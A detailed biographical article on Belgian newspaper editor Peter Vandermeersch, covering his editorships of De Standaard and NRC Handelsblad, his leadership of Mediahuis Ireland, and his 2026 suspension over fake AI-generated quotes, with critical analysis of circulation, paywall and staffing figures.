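# Peter Vandermeersch: editor of De Standaard and NRC, and head of Mediahuis Ireland

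## From history student to editor of De Standaard, 1961 to 2010

Peter Vandermeersch (born 1961) is a Belgian journalist who led two of the main Dutch-language quality newspapers. He was editor-in-chief of De Standaard, in Brussels, from 1999 to 2010, and of NRC Handelsblad, in the Netherlands, from 2010 to 2019. He then ran the Irish business of Mediahuis, the Belgian group that now owns both papers and the Irish Independent, as publisher until 2022 and as chief executive until 2025, according to Democrat Online's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026). In March 2026 Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship in journalism and society after NRC found fake quotes in 15 of the 53 pieces he wrote in that post. He had used AI language models to help write the pieces, as DutchNews reported in *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are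 fake* (2026).

Flemish newspapers used to belong to political and religious camps. Het Laatste Nieuws was liberal, De Morgen was socialist, and De Standaard, which first appeared in December 1918, was Catholic. Its front page carried the letters AVV-VVK, for "All for Flanders, Flanders for Christ", the slogan of the Catholic wing of the Flemish Movement. Much of what follows comes from Devoldere and Van der Straeten's *Kranten in crisis*, a long conversation from 2009 in which Vandermeersch and Pieter Broertjes, then editor-in-chief of the Dutch daily de Volkskrant, discussed their trade.

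The company behind De Standaard collapsed in 1976. Leading figures in Flemish politics and business were ready to save its titles, Freiermuth wrote in *AVV-VVK of VEV*, and the businessman André Leysen took them over with a new company, VUM. VUM, which hired Vandermeersch in 1988, changed its name to Corelio in 2006 and later became part of Mediahuis, the group that suspended him in 2026.

### From the archive to the newsroom

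Vandermeersch worked in archives before he became a journalist. He studied history at Ghent, started work as a trainee archivist in the Bruges city archive, and won a doctoral grant that took him to the archive at Simancas in Spain for a month, where the annual fiesta also took up a fair amount of his attention. He recounted this in *Mijn dagelijks brood*, an interview by De Keyzer (2008) in a journal for librarians and archivists. From 1986 to 1988 he was a research assistant at Ufsia, a university institution in Antwerp.

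Vandermeersch's doctorate was to be about Flemish intellectual life after the fall of Antwerp in 1585. A large part of the educated class fled, mostly to the north, and the city lost half its people. He wanted to know who had stayed and what had allowed intellectual life to recover. He never finished the doctorate, though part of the work appeared in a Cambridge University Press history of European universities. He also studied journalism in Paris and political science at Harvard, and later took management training at a Scandinavian institute.

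In 1988 Vandermeersch ran into Manu Ruys, a leading figure at De Standaard and at one time its editor-in-chief. Ruys listened to him talk at length about various subjects, then asked whether he shouldn't become a journalist. Vandermeersch joined the paper the same year. He worked on the culture and foreign desks, reported from Paris from 1992 to 1995, ran the paper's magazine and became deputy editor-in-chief.

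His time in Paris led to two books, *Het Frankrijk van Mitterrand* (1995) and *François Mitterrand, Koning of Paus?* (1997). For the second he read everything he could find on the French president, both praise and abuse. He compared Mitterrand to a seventeenth-century cabinet full of secret drawers, in which opening one drawer opens another. He said he put *Clinton in de val* (1998) together more quickly. It contains the charges of the prosecutor Kenneth Starr, Clinton's defence, and a long introduction made largely from articles Vandermeersch had already written. By his account, he had moved into his New York apartment on 10 January 1998, five days before the Lewinsky affair broke. When *De Standaard* called him back in 1999 to become editor-in-chief, he fought back tears on the flight to Brussels because he preferred reporting to the promotion.

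### Dropping the motto

One of Vandermeersch's first acts was to take AVV-VVK off the front page, starting with the issue of 30 September 1999. Many readers and subscribers took offence.

Ten years later, he told Devoldere and Van der Straeten that he would drop the motto again. He argued that De Standaard had long ceased to be the mouthpiece of Catholic Flanders, but that people still saw it as one, which hurt the paper. De Persgroep, the rival group led by Christian Van Thillo, wanted to make De Morgen the biggest quality paper in Flanders, and Vandermeersch believed that a paper with a Catholic motto would stop gaining readers. He also thought that De Standaard could write more freely about the Pope and the Church without the motto, because nobody could dismiss its articles as what one expects from a Catholic paper. He knew the decision had hurt a great many people, and he answered many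 of their letters himself.

The motto had sentimental value, but it had also told readers where De Standaard stood. Vandermeersch replaced it with a less definite position. He described a paper of the centre, neither centre-right nor centre-left, in which every side could argue about euthanasia, Belgium's language quarrels or the national football team, and said it would be more nuanced and more careful than De Morgen. But in the same conversation he conceded that people kept asking him how the two papers differed, and that on some days nobody would notice if the text of one ran in the layout of the other.

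Mark Deweerdt, a political journalist who had started at De Standaard in 1981, put the general worry in De Journalist (2007), the magazine of the Flemish journalists' union. He granted that newspapers had become more open. He was not sure that the old ideological camps had been a worse ailment than the commercial ones that replaced them. (Deweerdt had by then left journalism to work for the Christian Democrat Yves Leterme, head of the Flemish government, so he was not a neutral observer of that particular change.)

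Vandermeersch said in 2009 that the paper's readership had grown for six years in a row. The growth fits his argument about attracting new readers but is weak evidence for it. It began around 2003, some four years after the paper dropped its motto, and the format and much else changed during those years.

### Correspondents for a domestic desk

He also recalled all of the paper's foreign correspondents, having been one himself in two cities. He explained the decision with a story about a cold winter in Paris, when homeless people were freezing to death in the streets. He wrote a reportage about it, and De Standaard ran it prominently. People were freezing to death in Brussels too, but the paper printed nothing about them because it had no domestic desk. It had only a desk for the Wetstraat, the Brussels street whose name stands for national politics, so it could not cover a subject until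 politicians took it up. He concluded that De Standaard was built wrongly. He had to create a domestic desk at no extra cost, so he used money from the correspondents' budget.

By one careful measure, there was little wrong with De Standaard when Vandermeersch took over. Ruys had complained that the quality of the Flemish press was falling, and the political scientist Stouthuysen tested the claim in *De vermeende verpulping van de kwaliteitskrant*. He counted the articles on politics and economics with at least eight centimetres of text in the first two weeks of February, every five years from 1978. De Standaard published 29.9 such articles a day in 1978 and 42.8 in 1998. NRC Handelsblad also published 42.8 a day in 1998, while De Morgen and de Volkskrant published about 34 each.

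But Stouthuysen counted politics and economics, which De Standaard already covered. A man freezing to death a few streets from the newsroom would not have affected the index until a minister responded. The count therefore rebuts Ruys but not Vandermeersch's criticism.

The Paris story is a good argument for a domestic desk, but a much weaker one for having no correspondents abroad, at a paper that had been famous in the 1960s and 1970s for its independent foreign reporting. Vandermeersch tried to fill the gap by buying articles from NRC Handelsblad, The Washington Post and The Guardian, and by sending reporters abroad when he could. He also counted the paper's articles on Africa each year. He still described De Standaard as the most outward-looking Flemish paper, which his interviewers found paradoxical. He admitted that the paper was poorer because it could not convey what a country was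 like from the inside, and said he was madly jealous of the Dutch in this respect.

Broertjes had twenty correspondents, one of them in Belgium, and wanted to keep them. He believed that a paper needs its own reporters on the spot, and that recalling them is an easy way to save a few million but makes the paper less ambitious. He also argued that De Volkskrant had always followed emancipation movements, that these were now mostly in the Third World, and that Dutch readers should keep hearing how small their own problems were by comparison. But he was under pressure himself, and had just brought two correspondents home to save money. The uproar that followed pleased him because he saw it as a sign of what people expected of the paper.

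Later in the conversation Vandermeersch came close to conceding the point. He said an editor who replaces correspondents with bought-in copy can still try to make a good enough paper, but must give up the ambition of making the great quality paper. He defended himself by pointing to De Standaard's limited resources, and thought a Flemish editor should be somewhat modest. The two interviewers put its newsroom at 114 people, compared with 220 at de Volkskrant.

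At the end of February 2006, VUM made Vandermeersch general editor-in-chief of De Standaard, the popular Het Nieuwsblad with its Ghent edition De Gentenaar, and Het Volk. De Journalist quoted the job description, which covered both editorial policy and the "commercial positioning" of the titles, so the post included some of the publisher's work. He applied the same reasoning about scarce staff to the whole group and set about ending duplication. Two or three of his reporters, he said, had been writing the same report on the same match or reviewing the same restaurants. From then on, De Standaard would supply the group with politics, foreign news, economics and culture, and Het Nieuwsblad would supply sport and regional news.

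Pol Deltour of the union objected that copy had become highly interchangeable between the papers, more so than at De Persgroep, and feared for pluralism in the Flemish press. Vandermeersch replied that he was diversifying. Within a year, he said, Het Nieuwsblad had gone from seven people in the regions to almost thirty, and the total number of journalists had risen slightly. When Leterme presented a book, De Standaard's reporter covered the event and Het Nieuwsblad's interviewed four of Leterme's old schoolteachers. His reply was a fair answer about waste but a weaker one about pluralism, because the two newspapers now relied largely on one desk for their account of national politics. According to De Journalist, he added that if synergy became a tool for cutting costs, the papers would be slitting their own throats. In early 2009, Corelio was reported to be planning to cut 60 jobs, though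 the advertising slump alone could explain that.

### A smaller page

De Standaard went from broadsheet to compact size on 8 March 2004. Vandermeersch cheerfully told De Keyzer that he liked stealing ideas from foreign papers, and this one came from The Independent in London, which had started a compact edition in September 2003. That edition sold so well that The Independent dropped its broadsheet and called the broadsheet's end a happy event. The European Journalism Observatory's *The revolution that came from Switzerland* argued that the change was convenient for readers and asked why De Standaard and the others had waited so long.

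The Guardian faced the same choice and rejected the compact format. Inter Press Service reported that it wanted to protect "the integrity of The Guardian's journalism", and it chose a size between broadsheet and compact. Some of the unease about small pages surely came from their association with tabloids, which use the compact size. De Journalist (2004) counted 2,924,000 Flemish readers of paid newspapers that year, 0.6% more than the year before, but this figure covers the whole market and doesn't show whether the new format helped De Standaard.

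A better test of the paper's seriousness came in January 2009, when a young man killed two babies and a carer at a crèche in Dendermonde. De Standaard gave the killings 18 pages, which is a lot even allowing for its smaller page size. Devoldere and Van der Straeten asked whether this was the calm, analytical journalism one expects of a quality paper, and whether such papers were drifting towards human interest. They put this to both editors, along with a question about readers' contributions. Vandermeersch answered only the question about contributions, most of which he thought were twaddle. The paper's taste for lighter stories predated both the smaller format and his editorship. Stouthuysen had found a British "bikini granny" in the headlines of February 1998, and had judged that the fun was mostly in the presentation.

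Vandermeersch was also comfortable with marketing the paper. He put marketing staff at the centre of the newsroom, as Heldring (2010) recalled in *Van emancipatie tot expansie*, and saw no harm in being named marketer of the year.

### Three hundred thousand times fifteen

In 2009 he held a fellowship at Columbia University, for which he made six week-long trips to New York to discuss the state of the press with mostly American editors. He found them in despair. Some American papers drew up to 80% of their income from advertising, and the financial crisis had wiped out much of it. De Standaard drew only 40% from advertising, by his figure, and the rest from readers. He thought this made his paper safer but still vulnerable, because a generation was growing up for whom a printed newspaper was not a given, and he said nobody knew how to earn money from them.

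His plan for the newsroom was called the 0/1/7 model. The 0 stood for breaking news, published immediately on the website and by text message, the 1 for the daily paper, and the 7 for the weekend paper. A serious accident that caused widespread traffic jams, for example, would be reported on the website within minutes, but would appear in the next morning's paper only if there was more to say, such as that the roadworks were badly signposted. He thought De Standaard's website was still too much a copy of the printed paper, and he was moving staff to the web and the weekend paper. He expected the crisis to push newspapers towards either very thin dailies with a thick weekend edition, or no printed daily at all, with everything online during the week and a weekend paper thick enough to compete with the magazines.

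The problem was who would pay for the 0. Vandermeersch did the calculation for Devoldere and Van der Straeten using a rule of thumb from The New York Times that fifteen online readers bring in as much advertising money as one print reader. De Standaard had 300,000 print readers, more than three for every copy sold.

300,000 × 15 = 4,500,000

So the site would have needed four and a half million visitors a day. Vandermeersch rounded this up to every Fleming. It was actually about three-quarters of Flanders' roughly six million inhabitants, but reaching that many was just as impossible. A year earlier, he had put the site's traffic at about 150,000 visitors a day, a thirtieth of the number needed.

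The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of fifteen, which was an American paper's assumption. It fits badly with another figure he gave, that online advertising already brought in 10% of the advertising income of all Flemish newspapers together. If De Standaard was near that average, its online advertising had to grow about tenfold to match print advertising, not thirtyfold. On the other hand, the calculation understated the problem by leaving out payments from readers, which made up 60% of the paper's income and would disappear on a free site. A paper that stops printing does save money (Broertjes said distribution cost de Volkskrant more than its entire newsroom). But even a tenfold rise was out of reach, so De Standaard still could not live on a free website.

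Vandermeersch agreed with his publisher that the options were to make readers pay or to cut costs, and De Standaard was again debating whether to charge for access to its articles. He saw the public broadcaster as a large obstacle, because he thought nobody would pay for online news while the state financed a good site that offered it free. He wanted the government to make competition fairer, and he was willing to discuss subsidies for distribution and innovation, and help with VAT. Birgit Donker, then editor-in-chief of NRC Handelsblad, wanted none of the eight million euros that the Dutch government had set aside for innovation in the press, because she thought even the appearance of dependence would harm an independent paper. She too could accept lower VAT on digital editions.

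Few readers were paying online yet. In 2008 Vandermeersch told De Keyzer that De Standaard distributed 93,000 copies a day, about 5,000 of them to internet subscribers, half of whom lived abroad, and that the paper had grown by 4% the year before. For early 2009, his interviewers reported sales of almost 92,000 copies a day and nearly 3,000 people who had bought an online subscription or a day pass in the first quarter. The small drop between the two sets of figures means little, since they may not measure the same things. Vandermeersch also told De Keyzer that the paper's documentation desk had gone from eleven people to two because reporters now looked things up online themselves. He thought this had gone too far, and wanted more people who could judge whether what a reporter found was important and accurate.

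In mid-2010 Corelio confirmed that Vandermeersch was leaving to succeed Donker at NRC Handelsblad on 1 September. The company asked him to keep his seat on its board, according to VRT NWS's *Fleming becomes editor of top Dutch broadsheet*.

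## Editor-in-chief of NRC Handelsblad, 2010 to 2019

Vandermeersch took over a paper whose previous editor had just lost her post in a quarrel with its new owners. In 2009 De Persgroep, his Flemish rival, had bought the Dutch publisher PCM, which gave it all but one of the national dailies in the Netherlands. The competition authority therefore ordered it to sell NRC, according to DutchNews.nl's *NRC newspaper staff back takeover* (2009). This suited Birgit Donker, then the editor, and Gert-Jan Oelderik, the publisher. *De hoofdredacteur* (Wijfjes and de Jong, 2011), a book of interviews with Dutch editors, recounts that the two had been working in secret since 2008, under the code name Aurora, to get NRC out of PCM.

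The investment firm Egeria and the television channel Het Gesprek made the highest bid, about 70 million euros. According to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, the journalists feared another owner like Apax, the British buyout fund that had left PCM deep in debt, but they changed their minds and approved the sale by 207 votes with seven abstentions.

The good mood lasted four months. Derk Sauer, a part-owner of Het Gesprek who had built a newspaper and magazine business in Russia, became chairman of NRC's supervisory board. He had firm ideas about the paper's content and sometimes aired them in public. In a discussion paper he proposed less news and more analysis in NRC Handelsblad, an overhaul of its sister paper nrc.next, and new commercial products under the NRC name. Oelderik included some of these proposals in a business plan that would make the management, not the editor, responsible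 for the new products' content. Donker refused to agree, and her deputies and the editorial council backed her. In April 2010 the supervisory board pressed both Donker and Oelderik to leave. NRC wrote of an "unbridgeable difference of opinion about guaranteeing journalistic autonomy", according to DutchNews.nl's *NRC editor and publisher quit*.

Donker was the first NRC editor to join the company's management, and she told her interviewers that profitability safeguards independence. But her management position also allowed the supervisory board to ask her to leave.

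### The vote for an outsider

Hans Nijenhuis, who had made a success of nrc.next as its first chief, returned as publisher. He closed a quarterly magazine, the English-language website and the web television channel. He also warned that NRC was losing a reader every three minutes, which would mean 175,000 a year out of about 200,000 subscribers. Donker put cancellations at 30,000 a year, against tens of thousands of new subscriptions. The situation was less desperate than Nijenhuis suggested, but NRC did want an editor who could sell newspapers.

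Vandermeersch later told DutchNews.nl in *The Dutch are sometimes more emotional than they claim they are* (2017) that he "was elected editor" of what he called the best newspaper in the Dutch language. Strictly, NRC's management appoints the editor, after the editorial council selects a candidate and the newsroom puts the name forward. J.L. Heldring, an NRC columnist and former editor of one of the two papers that merged to form it, wrote that the great majority of the newsroom had voted for Vandermeersch, but gave no count.

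Heldring was surprised all the same. In *Van emancipatie tot expansie*, his column of 8 July 2010, he wondered whether the Dutch had been asleep while Flanders overtook them. He quoted a journalist at De Standaard who warned that the Dutch do not let anyone muzzle them and that Vandermeersch would have his hands full. He also asked whether a Fleming would now decide the paper's line on Dutch politics, and how it would handle disputes between the two countries, such as the one over the Iron Rhine, a freight railway from Antwerp to Germany across Dutch soil. The question was fair, since seven years later Vandermeersch still could not vote in Dutch national elections and was applying for a Dutch passport so that he could. But Heldring was not hostile, and ended by recalling that the Dutch Republic owed much of its prosperity to Flemish immigrants, whose exodus Vandermeersch had once planned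 to write his doctorate about.

### Marketers in the newsroom

Critics of the appointment objected mainly to the marketing staff Vandermeersch had brought into De Standaard's newsroom, a move he was proud of. Ben van der Velden, a former NRC journalist, wrote in Het Financieele Dagblad on 2 July that the appointment meant the definitive end of a fine journalistic product. He saw it as another step in the slow demolition of the wall between commerce and journalism.

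Vandermeersch had defended himself two years earlier, when his award as marketer of the year drew criticism. He admitted to De Keyzer that he had found the nomination rather odd himself, but on reflection he thought that good marketing and sound journalism were compatible. He believed readers had to trust a paper before anyone could market it, and he considered De Standaard and Het Nieuwsblad strong brands because readers relied on them.

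Dutch newspapers had reasons for keeping owners and commercial interests out of editorial decisions. In 1905, NRC's Rotterdam predecessor became the first paper in the country to draw up a statute giving the editor sole control over content. During the First World War, people thought De Telegraaf's anti-German line was its owner's private opinion and its well-paid editor was a figurehead. After the Second World War, critics said most legal newspapers had gone along with the occupier to protect their businesses. In 1974, a model statute gave editors throughout the press the final say. Philippe Remarque, who edited de Volkskrant from 2010, said he could point to such a statute if his owners ever went too far.

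The wall also had drawbacks. Kees Spaan, chairman of the Dutch newspaper publishers' association, complained in 2004 that a publisher had about as much say over content as a reader who sends in a letter, and that newsrooms used the statute to ignore the business. NRC's own past includes examples of indifference to readers. Heldring had known an editor who habitually left readers' letters unanswered, and he quoted the 1970 leading article in which the new paper told anyone who disliked its principles to take another paper. Kroon (2021) writes in *Slijpen aan de geest*, his history of the paper, that Henk Hofland, an editor of the other predecessor, wrote to people cancelling their subscriptions that, given their views, they were right to do so.

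Heldring thought the newsroom's vote might be a capitulation to commerce, or the end of an indifference, at times close to disdain, towards the people who have to buy the paper. He leaned towards the second view. But a week later, in NRC Handelsblad's *Redactie en directie* (2010), he recalled a director of the old Algemeen Handelsblad who had got his own article onto the opinion page under a pseudonym. Heldring wrote that he was glad to have always worked at a paper where he never noticed the management meddling.

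The vote cannot settle the matter, since journalists who wanted peace with the owners would have voted the same way as those who wanted more readers. Vandermeersch's defence doesn't settle it either. Few people would deny that good marketing and sound journalism can go together, but Van der Velden worried about the times when they conflict, and the defence doesn't address which would then prevail. Donker's dispute was also different. She had objected to a plan that took control of content away from the editor, whereas marketers can sit next to reporters without having any say over what they write.

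Two episodes from Vandermeersch's years at NRC bear on how close he was to the owners. He appeared with Sauer on the television talk show De Wereld Draait Door to discuss the paper's direction. Remarque found this a strange choice and said he would never have sat there beside his own proprietor. In early 2013, Vandermeersch said on the same programme that there was great tension between the size of the dividend and investment in the paper, according to inct.nl's *Kranten hadden nooit content gratis online moeten zetten* (2013). He added that newspapers needed a publisher with a passion for journalism, not just dividends. An editor who had given in to the owners would hardly have said that on television when asked about his own shareholders. Neither episode shows an owner or marketer changing an article, which would be needed to confirm Van der Velden's fear.

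### Tabloid, Amsterdam and a paid website

On 7 March 2011 NRC Handelsblad changed from broadsheet to tabloid, almost seven years to the day after De Standaard had reduced its page size. Nijenhuis promised that the content would stay the same except on Saturdays, when the paper would have more of a weekend feeling (Huijzer, 2011, *NRC al 7 maart over op tabloid*). Vandermeersch toured the talk shows to explain the change. Barbara van Beukering, editor of Het Parool, had found NRC institutional and distant, and thought it was already much better as a tabloid. Remarque felt that it was moving towards de Volkskrant, and told his own staff that they could no longer get away with mediocrity.

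In 2012, NRC moved from Rotterdam to the former options exchange on the Rokin, in the centre of Amsterdam. Heldring pointed out in *Terug naar Amsterdam* that NRC was the last national paper published outside the city. He granted that the move had its attractions, but worried about how NRC would stay distinct from the other papers. The architect replaced nearly all the concrete on the front of the building with glass and added a restaurant from which guests could see the newsroom. This was meant to bring journalists and readers together, inct.nl reported.

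NRC's website took longer to change, although Vandermeersch had already doubted in Brussels that a free site could pay. In the 2013 broadcast he said that newspapers should never have put their work online for free. He was right, but NRC did not launch a new site with paid access until October 2015. Subscribers to the printed papers got access free. Het Financieele Dagblad had charged for its site since 2011, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch dailies lose on print circulation, gain on digital readership* (2017). By 2016 almost 60% of that paper's paid circulation was digital, against an average of 30% at the other national dailies, according to inct.nl's *Kranten 2016* (2017). The business paper had an advantage in this comparison because its readers can claim the subscription as an expense.

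### The sale to Mediahuis

Egeria wanted its money back after four years. In April 2014 Sauer left the supervisory board, reportedly because Egeria had pushed him out, according to inct.nl's *Reuring in krantenland rond NRC* (2014). Egeria then put NRC up for sale. It held 91% of the shares and Sauer the other 9%. The new chairman of the board said he was looking for a buyer who supported the strategy of the editors and the management, and that profitability had risen sharply in recent years, Advocatie reported. (He was selling the company, so he had every reason to say so.)

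In December 2014, Mediahuis signed a deal to buy a reported 80% of NRC Media. Corelio, Vandermeersch's old employer, had put its newspapers into Mediahuis. A foundation for democracy and media and the investment company of the broadcasting association Veronica split the rest, according to inct.nl's *Verkoop NRC Media stap dichterbij* (2014). Gert Ysebaert, the head of Mediahuis, praised NRC's nuanced journalism.

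Since Corelio had wanted him to stay on its board, the deal raised a question about his loyalties. The best answer is that the works council, the editorial council and a foundation with a priority share all had to give their opinion on the sale. The works council was evidently not compliant, since it went to court over the appointment of a board member on behalf of the staff. Both councils eventually backed the sale by a large majority, according to Jameson Legal's *DLA Piper advises on sale NRC Media to Media House* (2015). The sale went through in February 2015, and Vandermeersch was again working for a Flemish newspaper group.

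### Whether nrc.next disappeared

Three months later, several media outlets reported that NRC wanted to get rid of nrc.next, its morning paper. Vandermeersch replied on his blog on 12 May 2015 that words such as "disappears", "want rid of" and "be absorbed" had started a story that the newsroom did not recognise. inct.nl's *Vandermeersch reageert op berichtgeving rond NRC Next* (2015) quoted him as saying that he and his colleagues were working on plans to invest in nrc.next and the website, and that he would have liked to prepare them away from publicity for a while longer.

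On 8 October a new, thicker nrc.next came out. Readers had liked the old one's clarity and inventiveness but found that it gave them slightly too little news, so the new one had two sections a day, one for news and one that was more personal. At the same time NRC merged its newsrooms. Largely separate teams had made NRC Handelsblad, nrc.next, the website and two smaller titles, but now one newsroom made all of them, for print and online. In its annual report, the company called this a historic turning point, according to inct.nl's *NRC eindigt 2015 met 5.000 abonnementen meer* (2016).

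In 2016 Vandermeersch adopted a digital-first policy, under which the newsroom worked for the website before the printed paper. He said that today's site had replaced "tomorrow's paper" as the main platform. Inct.nl's *NRC Media had goed jaar* (2017) reported that he also described the two printed titles as morning and afternoon editions of the same newspaper.

He was right that the morning paper would not disappear. It got more pages, and its name survived his editorship. But he had also rejected the word "absorbed", which describes fairly well what happened, since the paper lost its own newsroom within five months and was an edition of NRC Handelsblad within about a year. The press was roughly right about the direction, though its tone was wrong. The merger may well have been sensible, because a small paper with its own reporters is expensive, and he had cut duplicated work at Corelio on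 similar grounds.

### Readers and profits

The figures for his term come from different counts, so small differences between them mean little. The table's circulation figures for 2016 and 2017 cover print and digital subscriptions, weighted by type. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

| Year | NRC Handelsblad | nrc.next | Revenue | EBITDA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
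| 2010 | 204,000 | 80,000 | – | – | Wijfjes and de Jong |
| 2015 | – | – | €108.8m | €18.2m | inct.nl |
| 2016 | 193,351 | 44,936 | about €103m | €19.4m | inct.nl |
| 2017 | 202,097 | 46,510 | €105.3m | €22.4m | inct.nl |

The last row and the 2016 circulation come from inct.nl's *2017 goed jaar voor NRC* (2018). NRC Handelsblad's circulation was about the same near the end of his term as at the start, which was rare for a newspaper in that decade. The circulation of nrc.next, the morning paper, was much lower. NRC had been giving away some 20,000 copies of it around 2010, which explains only part of the fall.

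Digital subscriptions made up for the loss of printed copies. In 2016 alone, NRC Handelsblad lost 5.2% of its print readers while its digital readership grew 51%, according to the national readership count. The label on a 2012 press clipping from the paper gives a circulation of 199,335, and the label on a 2019 clipping, *CT scanner onthult foutje in driehonderd jaar oude bol*, gives 145,339. Neither label defines the figure, but if both count printed copies, print circulation fell by more than a quarter in six and a half years.

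Profits rose while revenue shrank. Donker reported a return of more than 10% for 2009. In 2017 EBITDA was 21% of revenue, though she may have been using a stricter measure. Egeria's *NRC Media* gives annual sales of 120 million euros under its ownership, well above NRC's revenue in any year from 2015 to 2017. The company attributed its better results in both 2015 and 2016 to lower costs. The accounts don't separate savings an editor could help make by merging newsrooms from those a publisher could make by negotiating a cheaper printing contract.

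The timing of the growth also makes it hard to give Vandermeersch most of the credit. Subscriptions were still under pressure in the first half of 2015 and picked up from the summer, before NRC launched its new site and the new nrc.next. The annual report attributed much of the improvement to keeping readers by selling them the right subscription, which is the publisher's work. It also said that fewer readers left and more joined than in any of the previous five years, and Vandermeersch had been editor for nearly all of that time. NRC's sales then grew for four years in a row under Mediahuis, inct.nl reported. De Standaard, which had the same owner but a different editor, also grew, by 3.1% in 2018.

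Vandermeersch still deserves some of the credit. NRC's revenue rose by 2.2% in 2017, while Dutch dailies together lost 2%, according to inct.nl. People were paying for the journalism, and he was responsible for it. He was modest about the 2017 results when they came out, saying that it remained a challenge to get online readers to contribute enough.

Early in 2019 Vandermeersch announced that he would step down in September. On 4 June the newsroom nominated René Moerland, then NRC's correspondent in Brussels, to succeed him. Moerland had led the renewal of nrc.next and the merger of the newsrooms in 2015, and had worked on the digital and print strategy of 2016, so the journalists were choosing continuity. He also joined the company's management alongside its chief executive, inct.nl's *René Moerland nieuwe hoofdredacteur NRC Media* (2019) reported. Donker had lost her post over the same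 combination of roles.

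## Running Mediahuis Ireland and writing about journalism, 2019 to early 2026

Vandermeersch had planned to write from Paris after his time as editor of NRC, and one of his last acts in the job was to appoint himself to the paper's bureau there. But Mediahuis was about to buy Independent News & Media (INM), Ireland's largest newspaper group, and he had been advising on the deal since the summer of 2018. He had an Irish wife and knew the country's press a little. In the spring of 2019 the Mediahuis chairman, Thomas Leysen, and its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, told him in a Dublin pub that he had to become INM's publisher. He told The Currency, an Irish business news site, in early 2020 that he refused at first but agreed over breakfast the next morning.

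Mediahuis paid about €146 million for INM, which had nearly €82 million in the bank. The stock market had valued the company at €3 billion in 2007. High Court inspectors were investigating how its previous leaders had run it, and Vandermeersch said he had never seen a company with such low morale.

As publisher, he oversaw the Irish Independent, the Sunday Independent, The Herald, the Sunday World, the Belfast Telegraph, Sunday Life and regional papers such as The Kerryman and the Wexford People. His role was broader than the one Oelderik and Nijenhuis had held at NRC. He supervised the editors of all the titles and managed relations with readers, including the prices they paid, while the chief executive, Marc Vangeel, handled finance, distribution, advertising and technology. The Irish Times reported that Vandermeersch succeeded Vangeel on 1 August 2022 and became responsible for the whole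 business.

Critics at NRC had feared for the separation between commerce and journalism, and in Dublin Vandermeersch worked on both from the start. By Christmas 2019 he had chosen new editors for the Irish Independent, the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, according to his diary of the year, Vandermeersch (2020), *From the Champs Elysées to Talbot Street*. He was also reviewing every columnist and writer in the company to decide who should stay.

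### Print second

"It's digital first and that means print second," he told the staff, and he banned the word "cannibalise" in the office. There was only print when he started out in the 1980s, and he expected there to be only digital by the time his son reached his age. He said his own generation had to manage both, but digital should take priority where the two conflicted.

His case was mostly financial. INM gave its journalism away online and filled the site with stories it would never have printed, because they drew clicks. He thought this damaged the newspapers' reputations, and he did not expect advertising to pay for the journalism in the long run. By his figures, NRC got 85% of its revenue from readers and INM only 40%. He also worried about delivering 70,000 or 80,000 copies of the Irish Independent a day, some as far as the villages behind Dingle, and wondered aloud whether it would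 be cheaper to give those readers a free iPad.

Vandermeersch wanted the newsroom to do "less reporting, more journalism" so that it would have something to sell. He thought its highest aim had been not to miss anything, which meant spending time on events that RTÉ, the public broadcaster, had already covered. He wanted it to spend that time on analysis and exclusive stories.

The plan's obvious weakness was that Irish newspapers sold single copies and INM had no subscribers of any kind. When NRC began charging online, its print subscribers already had access, so the new site had readers from the first day. INM had also tried to introduce a paywall in 2008, 2015 and 2017, according to Brooker (2025) in *Paywall launch was fourth-time lucky for Belfast Telegraph publisher*. Vandermeersch offered a case of champagne to the colleague who came closest to guessing how many people would be paying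 by the end of the first month. The guesses ranged from 150 to 1,250.

The paywall went up in February 2020, at a planned €2.50 a week. It had 8,500 subscribers by the end of the month and 22,000 by April. The lockdown surely helped with the later growth, but the first 8,500 subscribed before INM closed its offices in March. Those early subscriptions were also good evidence against Vandermeersch's own view in 2009 that nobody would pay for online news while a public broadcaster offered it free. RTÉ was offering it free in Ireland, and he continued to complain about that.

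"Less reporting, more journalism" has held up less well, because at least some readers will pay for ordinary reporting they could find elsewhere. Cormac Bourke, whom Vandermeersch had picked to edit the Irish Independent, told a conference in November 2025 that the paper had long left its court reports free because RTÉ and its competitors had the same stories. The paper then saw from its figures that court reports attracted subscribers and kept them reading, so it put all of them behind the paywall (Veseling, 2025, *Mediahuis Ireland's journey to 100,000 digital subscribers*).

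### Closures and redundancies

The first large cut came within months of the takeover, when INM shut its printing plant at Citywest in Dublin, which employed 84 people. Nearly two in three of them had already applied for voluntary redundancy. Siptu, the printers' union, objected that a profitable company was closing the plant, according to The Irish Times' *INM to shut its printing plant at Citywest in Dublin*. INM had also made two photographers compulsorily redundant, and a motion circulating among members of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) called their treatment "disgraceful".

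The journalists also wanted Mediahuis to reinvest INM's cash in the Irish company, and found Vandermeersch's answer at a staff meeting unsatisfactory. Mediahuis then moved €60 million of it to the parent group. He told The Currency that this was a loan, that an Irish bank would have charged INM for holding the money, and that the company could have it back within days. He admitted that management might have explained it badly. A loan is better than a dividend, but the union had asked what the money would be spent on, and he didn't answer that by explaining the loan's terms. He answered it better by saying that INM was hiring and had built a new website.

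In the same interview, which took place after the photographers had gone, he said that Mediahuis's idea was "not to fire people" but to bring them along from print to digital.

In March 2023 the company sought voluntary redundancies among its 350 editorial staff to create what it called "a single unified journalistic organisation", according to The Journal's *Irish Independent publisher Mediahuis seeking voluntary redundancies from editorial staff* (2023). It set no target number. Asked about the company's health, Vandermeersch cited revenue of almost €1 billion and operating profits of €150 million. Both figures cover the whole European group, so they are weak evidence of how the Irish newsrooms were doing.

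A second round of redundancies followed in January 2024. The company wanted to cut about 55 of its nearly 550 staff and warned of compulsory redundancies if it did not save €4 million, according to The Irish Times' *Irish Independent publisher seeks to cut 55 jobs in redundancy programme* (2024). Séamus Dooley, the NUJ's Irish secretary, expressed "grave concern", said nobody had consulted the union, and warned of serious consequences for newsrooms that had already shrunk. The Irish Times quoted him as fearing the loss of up to 55 editorial posts, but RTÉ reported that he said 30, which fits better with the company's plan to make about half the cuts in editorial jobs.

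Vandermeersch replied that media companies everywhere were struggling to pay for excellent journalism, and that a leaner organisation could keep producing it. By April the company had 50 fewer employees. Some redundancies were compulsory, though he kept these "to a minimum" and would not say how many there were, according to The Irish Times' *Loss of 50 jobs at news group Mediahuis Ireland* (2024). He was also hiring, including for six new podcasting jobs.

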